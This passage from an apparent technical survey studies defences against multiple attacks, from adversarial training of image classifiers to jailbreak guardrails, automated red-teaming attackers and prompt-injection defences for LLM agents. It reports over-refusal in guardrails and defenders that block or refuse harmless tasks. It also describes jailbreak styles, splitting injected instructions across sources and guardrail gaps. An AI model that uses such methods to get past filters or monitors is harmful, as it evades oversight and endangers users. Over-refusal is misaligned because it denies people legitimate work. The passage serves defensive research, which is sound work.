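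Theorem 1 shows that no combination of the features avoids this. Let s be the probability that a classifier outputs +1 when the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1, and let t be the probability that it outputs +1 in the reverse case. ℓ∞ noise reverses the weak features, so +1 examples become the first case, −1 examples become the second, and accuracy is ½(1 + s − t). ℓ1 noise reverses the strong feature, so +1 examples become the second case, −1 examples become the first, and accuracy is ½(1 + t − s). The two accuracies always add up to 1, so the average error is at least one half, which a classifier could match by always outputting +1.

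Even a partial conflict between defenses against two attacks can matter. In a variant of the task, one attacker uses ℓ∞ noise and the other moves the strong feature to a different position, as when an image is shifted or rotated. For one choice of parameters, Tramèr and Boneh found a separate classifier for each attack with an error below 10%, but estimated that any single classifier would have an average error of at least about 42.5%.

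Tramèr and Boneh use these artificial tasks to explain how a trade-off can arise no matter how much data or computing power a developer has. They do not treat the tasks as proof that real images behave the same way.

### What broad training cost in experiments

To measure the trade-off on real images, Tramèr and Boneh used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images with their correct labels. One version trained on the most damaging of the attacks on each image, and another trained on all of them. Robustness to several types usually cost 5 to 10 percentage points of extra error compared with models trained against each type separately. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the shares of images still classified correctly under attack were:

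| Trained against | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ1 noise | Worse of the two on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The more damaging of the two | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

By the same calculation as in the invented example, the broadly trained model has a lower average error than the model hardened for ℓ∞ noise once ℓ1 noise makes up more than about 10% of attacks. To beat the model hardened for ℓ1 noise, it needs ℓ∞ noise to make up more than about 23% of attacks, because hardening for ℓ1 noise also happened to give substantial protection against ℓ∞ noise. A developer who plans to harden against only one attack should therefore check which choice best protects against the others.

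The results were much worse on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many researchers considered easy. Tramèr and Boneh added ℓ2 noise, an intermediate type that limits the sum of the squared changes. Separate models kept 91.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ noise, 78.5% against ℓ1 and 71.8% against ℓ2. Without a trade-off, one model could have reached 71.8% against the worst of the three on each image. The two broadly trained models reached 52.4% and 49.9%.

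Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking. The attacks used in training look for a damaging change by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the model's error fastest. The model trained against ℓ∞ noise learned filters that discard pixel values below 0.3, the largest change that the noise could make. Since most MNIST pixels are zero, the gradient there became zero too, and the search could not find larger changes to a few pixels that would have fooled the model. This model kept 78.1% accuracy against a gradient-based ℓ2 attack but only 14.0% against an ℓ2 attack that used only the model's answers. The model trained against ℓ2 noise scored lower on the gradient-based attack, at 74.7%, but still had 71.8% when Tramèr and Boneh combined all their ℓ2 attacks, so a developer using only the gradient-based attack would have picked the model that was less robust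 to ℓ2 noise.

The broadly trained models learned the same kind of filter, so their training scores overstated their robustness. This is a particular risk of broad training because it covers more attacks, and a model can lower its training error by making the search for attacks fail without becoming robust to them.

### Attacks in combination

Protecting a model against each of several attacks may not protect it against mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who uses part of the perturbation budget for one type of change and the rest for another. When the attacker mixed ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts, the broadly trained MNIST model fell from 83.8% accuracy to 62.6%, and the CIFAR-10 model fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

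Whether combining two attacks can do more damage than the worse one alone depends on how damage grows with the attacker's budget. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, half of one noise budget does half the damage, so a mixture of two kinds of noise can't do more than the worse of the two. Shifts don't scale this way, because a small shift can sometimes do as much damage as the largest one allowed. An attacker can then make the small shift and use most of the budget for noise.

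Mixing noise types can also defeat more complex classifiers. With different budgets in the artificial task, Tramèr and Boneh constructed a classifier that errs at most 35% of the time when the attacker must choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, but no classifier can do better than guessing if the attacker may divide the budget between them. A third of the ℓ1 budget is enough to set the strong feature to zero, and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget removes the information in the weak features.

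### How later training methods narrowed the gap

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that the earlier training methods found poor compromises. Those methods ran a separate search for each type of noise and compared the results at the end. Their replacement, multi steepest descent, runs one search, trying a move of every type at each step and keeping the one that raises the model's error most.

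Compared with Tramèr and Boneh's published results, the new method raised accuracy against the worst noise on each image from 52.4% to 65.2% on MNIST and from 61.1% to 63.2% on CIFAR-10. With the best accuracies of the separately hardened models as the ceiling, the gap shrank from 19.4 to 6.6 points on MNIST and from 5.1 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10. But under a stricter test with more attacks and ten random restarts, the same MNIST model scored 58.4%. Differences in testing can therefore account for some of the apparent progress between papers.

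*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) supports this caution. It reports results for several methods on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of model and the same test. Multi steepest descent reached 43.9% accuracy, and the older method of training on the most damaging attack reached 44.0%. Maini and colleagues had found a clear advantage for their method, but they had also found the older one hard to tune: on MNIST, only about 10% of the settings they tried brought it above 40% accuracy.

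RAMP reached 44.6%, a lead about as large as the variation between training runs. It takes images that the model classifies correctly under one attack and trains the model to give similar answers under another. It also adds the parts of ordinary training that don't conflict with adversarial training. When Jiang and Singh applied the first technique to larger models already robust to ℓ∞ noise, the best result rose to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied dataset. On ImageNet, the best RAMP model was 5.7 points more robust than one fine-tuned with a rival method, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 2.4 points lower.

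The strongest argument for breadth in these experiments may be the results on attacks absent from training. Jiang and Singh tested six, including artificial fog, snow and elastic distortion. Models hardened against one type of noise classified between 12.8% and 19.1% of images correctly under all six. The older broad method reached 24.4% and RAMP 26.1%. The figures are low, but they suggest that training against several attacks can also help against attacks outside that set.

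Training against one attack can still weaken resistance to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) tested 21 attacks by training briefly against each and measuring the change in accuracy against all 21. The changes added up to a small net loss. Training against bounded noise helped with most attacks that imitate natural changes such as weather, but training against most of those attacks weakened resistance to noise. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which chooses among several specialised sub-networks for each image, reached 18.2% accuracy against the worst of three noise types on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, compared with 15.2% for multi steepest descent.

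### What carries over to agents

These results come from image classification, and their percentages don't measure how often an agent would fail. A limit on pixel changes can't describe the ways to reword an email, and Theorem 1 concerns one artificial task. But the trade-off can arise whenever different attacks disguise different clues and the defender can't tell which clue to trust. A filter that judges messages by sender and wording could face this problem if some attackers take over trusted accounts and others imitate ordinary office language.

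In Theorem 1, the attacker alters examples with both labels, but someone attacking an agent usually disguises malicious messages and has little reason to make harmless ones look malicious. So a filter can flag a message if either the strong feature or the weak features look malicious. In the numerical example above, with +1 meaning harmless and −1 meaning malicious, this filter would miss about 5% of attacks that disguise the weak features and about 2% of those that disguise the strong one. But it would flag 7.2% of harmless messages, compared with 5.0% for the strong feature alone and 2.3% for the weak ones alone. For agents, the main drawback of broad protection may therefore be more false alarms.

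A developer who combines measures should also test combined attacks. An attacker might put half of an instruction in an email and the other half in a web page, so that a separate filter for each source flags neither half.

### The price in usability and speed

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured such costs for agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator. They gave the agents 300 safe instructions and 300 dangerous ones, such as starting a fire. They disguised the dangerous ones with five jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model complies when it should refuse. Then they tested six guardrails, which are external checks that can stop an agent before it causes harm. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, planning the actions, the shares of attacks that ended in the intended harm were:

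| Attack | No guardrail | EMBGuard | Llama Guard | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 32.4% | 16.4% | 24.8% | 4.4% |
| Fictional setting | 55.3% | 20.1% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Demand for action steps despite refusal | 48.1% | 5.7% | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| Computer-optimised suffix (POEX) | 53.2% | 21.0% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| Repeated rewriting by an AI (RoboPAIR) | 49.7% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 3.4% |
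| Average | 47.7% | 19.7% | 20.1% | 5.8% |

The figures for EMBGuard and Llama Guard are for versions that read only the text of the instruction, before the agent plans anything. Their averages are almost equal, but EMBGuard did better on four attacks and much worse on RoboPAIR. If the other four attacks are equally common, Llama Guard is safer once RoboPAIR makes up more than about 21% of attacks. The averages are close because RoboPAIR makes up 20% of the benchmark, and they would be further apart in most real mixes of attacks.

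A guardrail can provide broad protection by stopping almost everything, including safe instructions. RoboSafe, which checks every action immediately before the agent carries it out, let 7.2% of attacks and 9.0% of safe instructions through without intervening, so it hardly distinguished between them. The agent completed 11.3% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail, and took 4.45 times as long. Results were similar with a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, where RoboSafe let through 22.5% of attacks and 25.1% of safe instructions.

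Whether to switch from Llama Guard to RoboSafe depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they cause. Llama Guard intercepted only 2.7% of safe instructions. If one instruction in a hundred is an attack, switching to RoboSafe would prevent about 14 harmful outcomes per 10,000 instructions but interrupt about 8,700 more safe tasks. A harmful outcome would have to be roughly 600 times as bad as an interrupted task to justify the switch, which is plausible for a house fire but not for a scratched table.

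AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to each action, left the agent almost as useful and fast as before. It intercepted 3.4% of safe instructions and added 3% to the running time, but 35.6% of attacks still caused the intended harm. None of the guardrails tested was best on all three of safety, usability and speed.

Defenses that covered a broad range of attacks also didn't always work equally well across models. MADRA, in which several AI agents debate whether an instruction is safe, missed 22.1% of attacks with GPT-4o and 47.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang and colleagues tailored their attacks to the agents, not the guardrails, so attackers who adapt to a guardrail could succeed more often.

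### Dividing limited checks among several attackers

Instead of choosing one measure and applying it all the time, a defender who can't check everything can choose at random what to check. Police at Los Angeles airport began doing this in August 2007 with a system called ARMOR, which Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The airport had more approach roads than checkpoints, and an attacker who watched a fixed schedule could learn to avoid it. ARMOR generated random schedules for the checkpoints and later for dog patrols, with more coverage where an attack would do more damage.

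The method behind it is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing a response. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, illustrate the value of commitment with a small table. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes before the follower's:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
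| **Leader plays down** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, "up" is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to "down", the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a fair coin toss, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so it plays right and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader does best by playing "up" just under two thirds of the time, which gives an average of almost 3.67.

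ARMOR used a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender doesn't know which type of attacker will appear but assigns a probability to each. This assignment is the prior. The defender chooses x, the probabilities of its own options, to maximise

Σ p_k · R_k(x, a_k(x)),

where p_k is the prior probability of attacker type k, a_k(x) is the attack that suits this type best once it knows x, and R_k is the defender's payoff. The calculation averages over types of attacker but lets each one adapt. It is less pessimistic than a full worst case, since each attacker pursues its own goals and has limited options.

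Suppose, for example, that a company can have a person review either the emails or the web pages that an agent reads each day, but not both, and that review stops every attack on the reviewed route. Attackers know how often each route is reviewed but not on which days. Some can only send email, while the rest can use either route and pick the one reviewed less often. If 70% of attackers can only use email, reviewing email every day lets 30% of attacks through, and an even split lets 50% through. If only 40% are limited to email, reviewing email every day lets 60% through, while an even split still lets 50% through. The even split is better when more than half of the attackers can use either route.

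The answer is only as reliable as the payoffs and the prior. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the ARMOR team obtained the payoffs by consulting airport safety experts and found the system especially hard to evaluate because attacks are rare. Agent developers can run thousands of simulated attacks to measure how often each one succeeds, but they can't use these simulations to measure who will attack or what the attackers will learn about the defence. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the defender's dilemma when it is unclear whether attackers can observe the strategy.

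### When hardening for one attack is the right choice

The case for hardening against one attack is clearest when the fix does no harm elsewhere, such as stripping hidden comments in a project that doesn't use them. The developer should still rerun the other attacks and some ordinary tasks to confirm this, since training against one attack has often weakened image classifiers against others.

Specialised measures also make sense when the system can reliably identify which one to apply. Tramèr and Boneh noticed that rotated CIFAR-10 images had black pixels at the edges. A system could have sent those images to the model hardened against rotation and the rest to the model hardened against noise, which would have given the best possible average. An attacker might still exploit the switch by adding or removing black pixels. An agent's harness can often choose more reliably because it has a record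 of whether a text came from the mailbox or from a banking tool. It could use PIGuard, the filter that did well on emails, for the mailbox and a filter trained on tool outputs for the banking tool. This works only if the attacker can't change the recorded source.

If a single measure must be used against every attack, hardening it against one attack is the better choice when the others are rare and attackers would find it hard to switch. These conditions may hold for an internal agent that reads from a single source, but they're a poor assumption for an agent that browses the open web. An attack already under way can also justify a narrow fix, because blocking it quickly may matter more than finding the best compromise. The broader measure should stay in place if it can run alongside the narrow fix.

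Hardening for one attack can also be justified if that attack does more damage than others. In the example at the start, suppose a successful attack A does ten times as much damage as a successful attack B. Expected damage is then lower with P until B reaches 61% of attacks, compared with 13.5% when the damage was equal.

A developer who chooses P should keep watching attack B's share of all attacks. P's alerts will understate that share, because P misses 40% of B attacks and only 1% of A attacks. When B reaches the original threshold of 13.5% of all attacks, it will make up less than 9% of the attacks that P catches.

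## Training against many attackers and in many environments

Researchers could train image classifiers against several attack types because they had defined those types in advance. Nobody can list every tool, website and attacker an agent will encounter, so its training has to produce variety in other ways. The main methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards.

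### Four training objectives

Let θ stand for the weights that training adjusts, and L(θ, z) for the loss in case z. Domain randomisation draws a new environment for each practice run and minimises the average risk:

minimise over θ: E[L(θ, z)], with z drawn from P.

The designer chooses P, which might be a range of friction values for a robot or a list of harnesses and tools for a language-model agent.

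EPOpt instead minimises the tail average by training only on the small fraction of environments where the policy currently does worst, as Vinitsky, Du and colleagues explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020).

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst-group risk:

minimise over θ: max over g of R_g(θ).

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) keeps a weight q_g for each group. After every training step, it multiplies each weight by exp(η R_g), where R_g is the group's loss and η sets how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The model then trains on the weighted loss.

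Suppose an agent runs in four equally common harnesses and fails in 2%, 4%, 10% and 40% of cases. Domain randomisation gives each harness a quarter of the training. EPOpt, set to train on the worst half, splits the training equally between the last two. Group DRO with η = 1 would give the worst harness 91% of the weight after ten steps if the failure rates stayed the same. This extra weight helps only if training can fix the failures in that harness. Once a model fits all its training cases perfectly, every group has a loss of zero, so Group DRO no longer has any effect, even if the groups still differ on new cases.

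The fourth option replaces the list of environments with a search. An adversary, which is a second policy with weights φ, learns to make the agent fail:

minimise over θ: max over φ of L(θ, φ).

With a population of n adversaries, the objective becomes

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max over φ_i of L(θ, φ_i).

On paper, the two formulas are equivalent. Every adversary faces the same agent and could find the same worst disturbance, so the average of the n maxima equals the single maximum. If a population helps, the reason must lie in how training searches for a solution. (Wasserstein training, which covers every population within a set distance of the sample, is mainly of interest for the guarantees it offers.)

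### Why a single adversary can leave an agent exposed

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north at every step. When the wind stops, it keeps pushing and may fall over.

Randomizing the adversary's actions doesn't solve this, because standard adversaries add fresh noise at each moment. The robot learns either to cancel a nearly constant wind or to expect gusts that even out. It never learns that a strong wind might blow from one side for the whole walk, and that it can't know in advance which side.

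A simple example shows how training against a single adversary can go wrong. Suppose the adversary sets the wind w to +1 or −1, the robot chooses a lean x, and the loss is (x + w)². The lean with the lowest worst-case loss is 0, which gives a loss of 1 in either wind. But a robot trained against w = +1 will choose x = −1, for a loss of 0. The adversary then switches to w = −1, which raises the loss to 4, the robot switches to x = +1, and the cycle continues. Whenever training stops, the robot is leaning to one side. If the robot instead trains against two adversaries, one for each wind direction, its best response is to stand upright at x = 0, and neither adversary gains by switching.

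Nothing in the population's objective forces the adversaries onto different sides. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and on noise in the training to separate them. Their algorithm, RAP, works as follows:

1. Give the agent and n adversaries random starting weights.
2. Before each practice run, choose one adversary, each with equal probability.
3. Let the two act together until the run ends. The adversary's action is added to the agent's, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
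4. After a batch of runs, update the agent from all of them, and each adversary only from the runs it took part in.
5. Repeat until training converges.

The agent's actions range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. The program applies the two limits separately. If it limited their sum, the agent could cancel the adversary by always acting at full strength.

### What populations added on three simulated robots

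Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method on Hopper (a one-legged robot), Half-Cheetah (two legs) and Ant (four legs). An agent can earn a high reward in training because its adversary is weak, so they swapped adversaries between training runs that had started from different random weights. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while agents trained against three were robust to all of them.

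This could also have happened if the three adversaries were weaker than the single one, so the results on changed robots are better evidence. Vinitsky and colleagues chose training settings on robots with altered mass and friction, then tested the agents on eight new combinations in which some body parts had high friction and others low. The domain randomisation agent had an advantage, because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that were used to choose the settings. The average rewards on the eight held-out combinations, over ten training runs, were:

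| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

On Hopper, training against three adversaries came within 3% of domain randomisation without anyone specifying what might vary. On Ant, training against a population was almost no better than training against one adversary, and domain randomisation did better than both. The best number of adversaries is also uncertain. Hopper's results improved up to three adversaries and then generally declined, possibly because total training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less.

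Domain randomisation failed on Half-Cheetah, where the agent learned to do well at low friction and did much worse at other friction levels. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this happened because the objective was an average. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent trained without randomisation had a higher average over the same friction range (5,659, against 3,864). Training therefore missed a better solution to its own objective. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. A developer who randomises harnesses or tools should therefore check that the trained agent beats the original on the training mix before evaluating it on new cases.

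Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no convincing theory of why populations of adversaries help. Several adversaries may approximate a random choice among strategies, as in the wind example, or may just make it more likely that at least one of them is strong. If the second explanation is right, a developer could train several adversaries separately and keep the best.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

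For language models, the adversary is usually a second language model that rewrites requests. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains such an attacker alongside a defender, the model to be made safe. An ordinary model often refuses to write attacks, so the attacker first learns from worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. The two models then take turns training, with the defender practising on requests rewritten by the frozen attacker before the attacker practises on the frozen defender.

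Both models learn by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for the same input, and each output's reward r_i becomes an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The defender earns reward for giving an answer that a separate judge model rates safe, for refusing a harmful request, and for answering a harmless one. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a small term for using the right format. Half the requests are harmless, because if all of them were harmful, the defender could score perfectly by refusing everything.

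Wen and colleagues prove that in an exact solution of this game, the defender never gives an unsafe answer if a safe refusal is always available. A defender that responds optimally to every prompt can always refuse, so it never gives an answer that scores worse than refusing. Training only approximates such a solution, and "safe" in the theorem means safe according to the reward.

In tests with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark, WildGuardTest, from 36.5% to 2.3%. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from having an attacker that keeps learning. Wen and colleagues compared several variants on WildJailbreak, which contains both disguised harmful requests and harmless ones written to look like attacks:

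| Training of the defender | Attacks that succeed | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Attacker that is never updated | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary model as attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The defender trained with the full method was the easiest of the trained defenders to attack, but it remained useful. A defender trained against an attacker that kept learning let through 7 more attacks per hundred than one trained against a frozen attacker, but it refused 5 fewer harmless requests per hundred and was much better at following ordinary instructions. These results support co-training as a way to avoid excessive refusals, but they don't show that it lowers the attack success rate.

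### Rewarding variety and replaying old attacks

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a remedy for each of two weaknesses in this kind of training. The attacker may settle on a few tricks that work, and the defender may forget how to handle earlier attacks while it adapts to the latest ones.

To keep the attacker varied, DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, which makes 120 cells. The attacker names the cell it is aiming for and earns a bonus if the attack makes the stored collection more even. Let H be the entropy of the collection, a measure of how evenly the attacks spread over the cells. The bonus is

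max(0, increase in H from this attack / largest increase any cell could give).

Suppose there are only four cells, and ten stored attacks fall into them as 6, 2, 1 and 1. A new successful attack earns the full bonus of 1 in either of the last two cells, 0.40 in the second, and nothing in the first. Dividing the increase in H by the largest possible increase keeps the bonus from shrinking as the collection grows and each new attack changes H less. Unsuccessful attacks get half the bonus, so the attacker still has some reason to explore.

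To prevent forgetting, DACE stores successful attacks and mixes some of them into each round of the defender's training. For every stored attack it counts s successes and f failures against the defender, and estimates the probability that the attack still works as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

The program multiplies both counts by 0.9 each round, so older results have less influence. It then chooses attacks partly at random, favouring those that probably still work and those with too few trials to tell. One refusal doesn't remove an attack from the pool, because the defender might have refused by chance.

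Yu and colleagues tested both methods on harmful requests from HarmBench, using five automated attack programs that neither had trained against, as well as the requests in their original wording. The average attack success rates over these six conditions were:

| Defender | No added training | MAGIC | DACE | DACE's margin over MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.08% | 27.45% | 23.12% | 4.33 points |
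| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.22% | 21.67% | 14.79% | 6.88 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.47% | 20.47% | 9.17% | 11.30 points |

DACE did better in all 18 comparisons, but its lead was uneven. On Qwen2.5-7B, two of the six conditions accounted for three quarters of the margin, and the strongest attack program still succeeded 42.8% of the time. Attacks spread over several messages remained a larger problem. In a test that counted a request as broken if any of ten strategies worked, 94.9% of requests were broken with no added training, 85.4% with MAGIC and 79.1% with DACE. Neither method had trained its defender on such attacks.

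### How an attacker's range narrows

If the attacker keeps using similar attacks, the defender trains against only a small part of the population it will face. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) reported that attackers trained with GRPO tended to settle on a few ways of framing requests. The best defender failed against 1.7% of the attacks in WildGuardTest but 24.0% of those in DAN, a set of human-written jailbreaks. The paper suggests that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the difference.

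Two studies from November 2026 measured the effect. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters against a smaller defender. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between the attacks for request b after update u. The measure, called attack diversity retention, is

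ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where update 0 is the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as before training.

In three runs of 24 attacker updates, ADR ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. A team that watched only the success rate would have seen steady progress. Requests presented as fiction or as hypothetical questions rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

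ADR fell partly because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks were already closer together before any training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so about four fifths of the decline remained. These adjusted values are less certain because most later attacks fell into the longest category.

Tava's follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause by changing one part of the training at a time:

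| Training | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Attacks that succeed after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both learn | 0.891 | 0.552 | 83.7% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67.3% |
| Both learn, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53.4% |

None of these changes prevented the narrowing. A defender that kept learning delayed it by about six updates, and a lower learning rate delayed it further, partly because the attacker in that version also improved more slowly. The differences in timing are uncertain because each version ran only once. The first two versions had identical settings until after the second update, but their ADR already differed by 0.16 at that point.

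The most likely cause is the reward, which counted only success. Attacks that resembled a successful attack from the previous round succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks, even when the defender never changed. Successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates of the earlier study. Each update therefore probably moved the attacker toward a smaller group of attacks, and the next round's successes came from that group. Tava didn't test a different reward, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

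Bullwinkel and colleagues had only partial success with two methods that keep a model's choice of individual words more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. They recommend rewarding new strategies instead, because an attacker can vary its wording indefinitely while repeating the same trick.

DACE rewards new strategies. Late in training, its attacker used 88% of the grid's cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. But the entropy of the two attackers was almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.38 out of a possible 4.79, which is about as much variety as using 32 and 29 cells equally often. DACE's attacker therefore tried many more cells but used most of them rarely. The two sets of labels aren't fully comparable, because DACE's attacker named its own cells, while Yu and colleagues labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

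Unlike RAP, none of these methods trains several attackers at once. DACE comes closest, because its store of old attacks exposes the defender to earlier versions of the attacker along with the current one. Training against a stronger attacker also helps. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with one twice that size, the success rate of attacks on the finished defender fell from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, but the share of harmless look-alikes that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

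### Whether safety learned with one set of tools carries over to others

Training in many environments would matter less if an agent could learn safety with one set of tools and apply it to the rest. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, tested this with ReDiR, a method for dealing with users who split a harmful job into requests that look harmless on their own.

Before each action, ReDiR runs the agent's own model over the whole conversation with a small set of extra weights switched on. This pass produces eight vectors that summarise any evidence of risk. ReDiR then adds these vectors to the model's input and switches the extra weights off, and the original model chooses the action.

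To create training examples, Dai and colleagues gave the same model each harmful task openly and in one piece, and kept the responses that safely ended the task. They then trained the extra weights to make the model respond the same way when the task was split up. The training also penalised changes in the model's behaviour on harmless tasks.

All 55 training tasks used a file system. The test covered 295 tasks in eight other settings, including a command line, a database, a note-taking service and online shops. Dai and colleagues also ran AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection instead. The attack success rates were:

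| Model | Eight new tool settings, no defence | Eight new tool settings, ReDiR | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

The protection carried over to new tools much better than to a new kind of attack. With Qwen3.5-9B, it cut successful attacks by about 90% in the eight new settings but by only 37% in AgentDojo. One likely reason is that the eight settings and the training tasks share a benchmark, a harness and a way of splitting up harmful jobs, so the vectors had to detect the same pattern in both. Two other defences that adapted to the same 55 tasks did worse in the new settings, with attack success rates of 15.9% to 33.6% for one and 26.1% to 51.9% for the other.

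Dai and colleagues chose the number of vectors and other training parameters by comparing values on sample tasks that included two of the eight settings, the command line and the database, so these two were less new than the other six. Some alternative values let through 20% to 43% of attacks on the sample, while the chosen ones let through none. The result doesn't depend on those two settings, however. In the other six, ReDiR with Qwen3.5-9B let through 9 of 155 attacks, or 5.8%.

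After ReDiR training, the model refused none of 50 harmless tasks, though the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%. ReDiR seems to depend on training examples that closely match the model. When Dai and colleagues used example responses from a different model, Kimi-K2.5, the attack success rate on 30 sample tasks rose from zero to 36.7%. A developer with several models would therefore probably need to repeat the training for each one.

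### Signs that training has overfitted

The swap test from the robot experiments works for language models as well. Yu and colleagues ran three attackers on 600 harmful requests against the defenders from MAGIC and DACE. The attack success rates were:

| Attacker | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model without attack training | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC's attacker | 3.8% | 3.7% |
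| DACE's attacker | 16.3% | 5.3% |

DACE's attacker succeeded against MAGIC's defender more than four times as often as MAGIC's own attacker did. MAGIC's attacker had become weak in general, and its success rate against four other models fell from 43.9% halfway through training to 14.3% at the end.

DACE's attacker was still strong, succeeding 67.7% of the time against those four models. Yu and colleagues attribute its low score against DACE's defender to a better defence. But an attacker with no attack training did almost twice as well as DACE's attacker against that defender, which suggests that the defender had partly adapted to the specific attacker it trained against.

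A developer can also watch for these signs during training:

- The attacks start to look alike. In Tava's run with both models learning, the most common four-word opening eventually appeared in 83% to 88% of the attacks.
- Old attacks begin to work again. To detect this, the developer can replay stored attacks and subtract their original success rate from the current one. A positive average means that the defender is forgetting.
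- The defender refuses more harmless requests. When Wen and colleagues kept the attacker frozen, the share of safe requests that the defender answered on the XSTest benchmark fell from 94.0% to 81.2%.
- The improvement disappears under another judge. MAGIC and DACE used the same judge model for training and for many of their tests, so a defender could have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. DACE kept its lead over MAGIC when Yu and colleagues scored the answers again with two other judges.

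## Placing the protection outside the model

Safety training affects only the model that receives it, so a developer who switches to another model has to repeat the training, or at least the tests. A rule in the harness can avoid this. If the program that makes payments rejects every transfer above $1,000 that lacks a manager's approval, no model can make such a transfer on its own, even if an attacker has manipulated it. A model could still make ten transfers of $900, because the rule doesn't limit the total.

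Prompt injection is harder to stop with a rule because the harmful action, such as sending an email, is often one the agent needs for its work. The rule therefore has to depend on where the agent's instructions and data came from.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to enforce rules of this kind. It divides the work between two language models, which can be copies of the same one, and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs code. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

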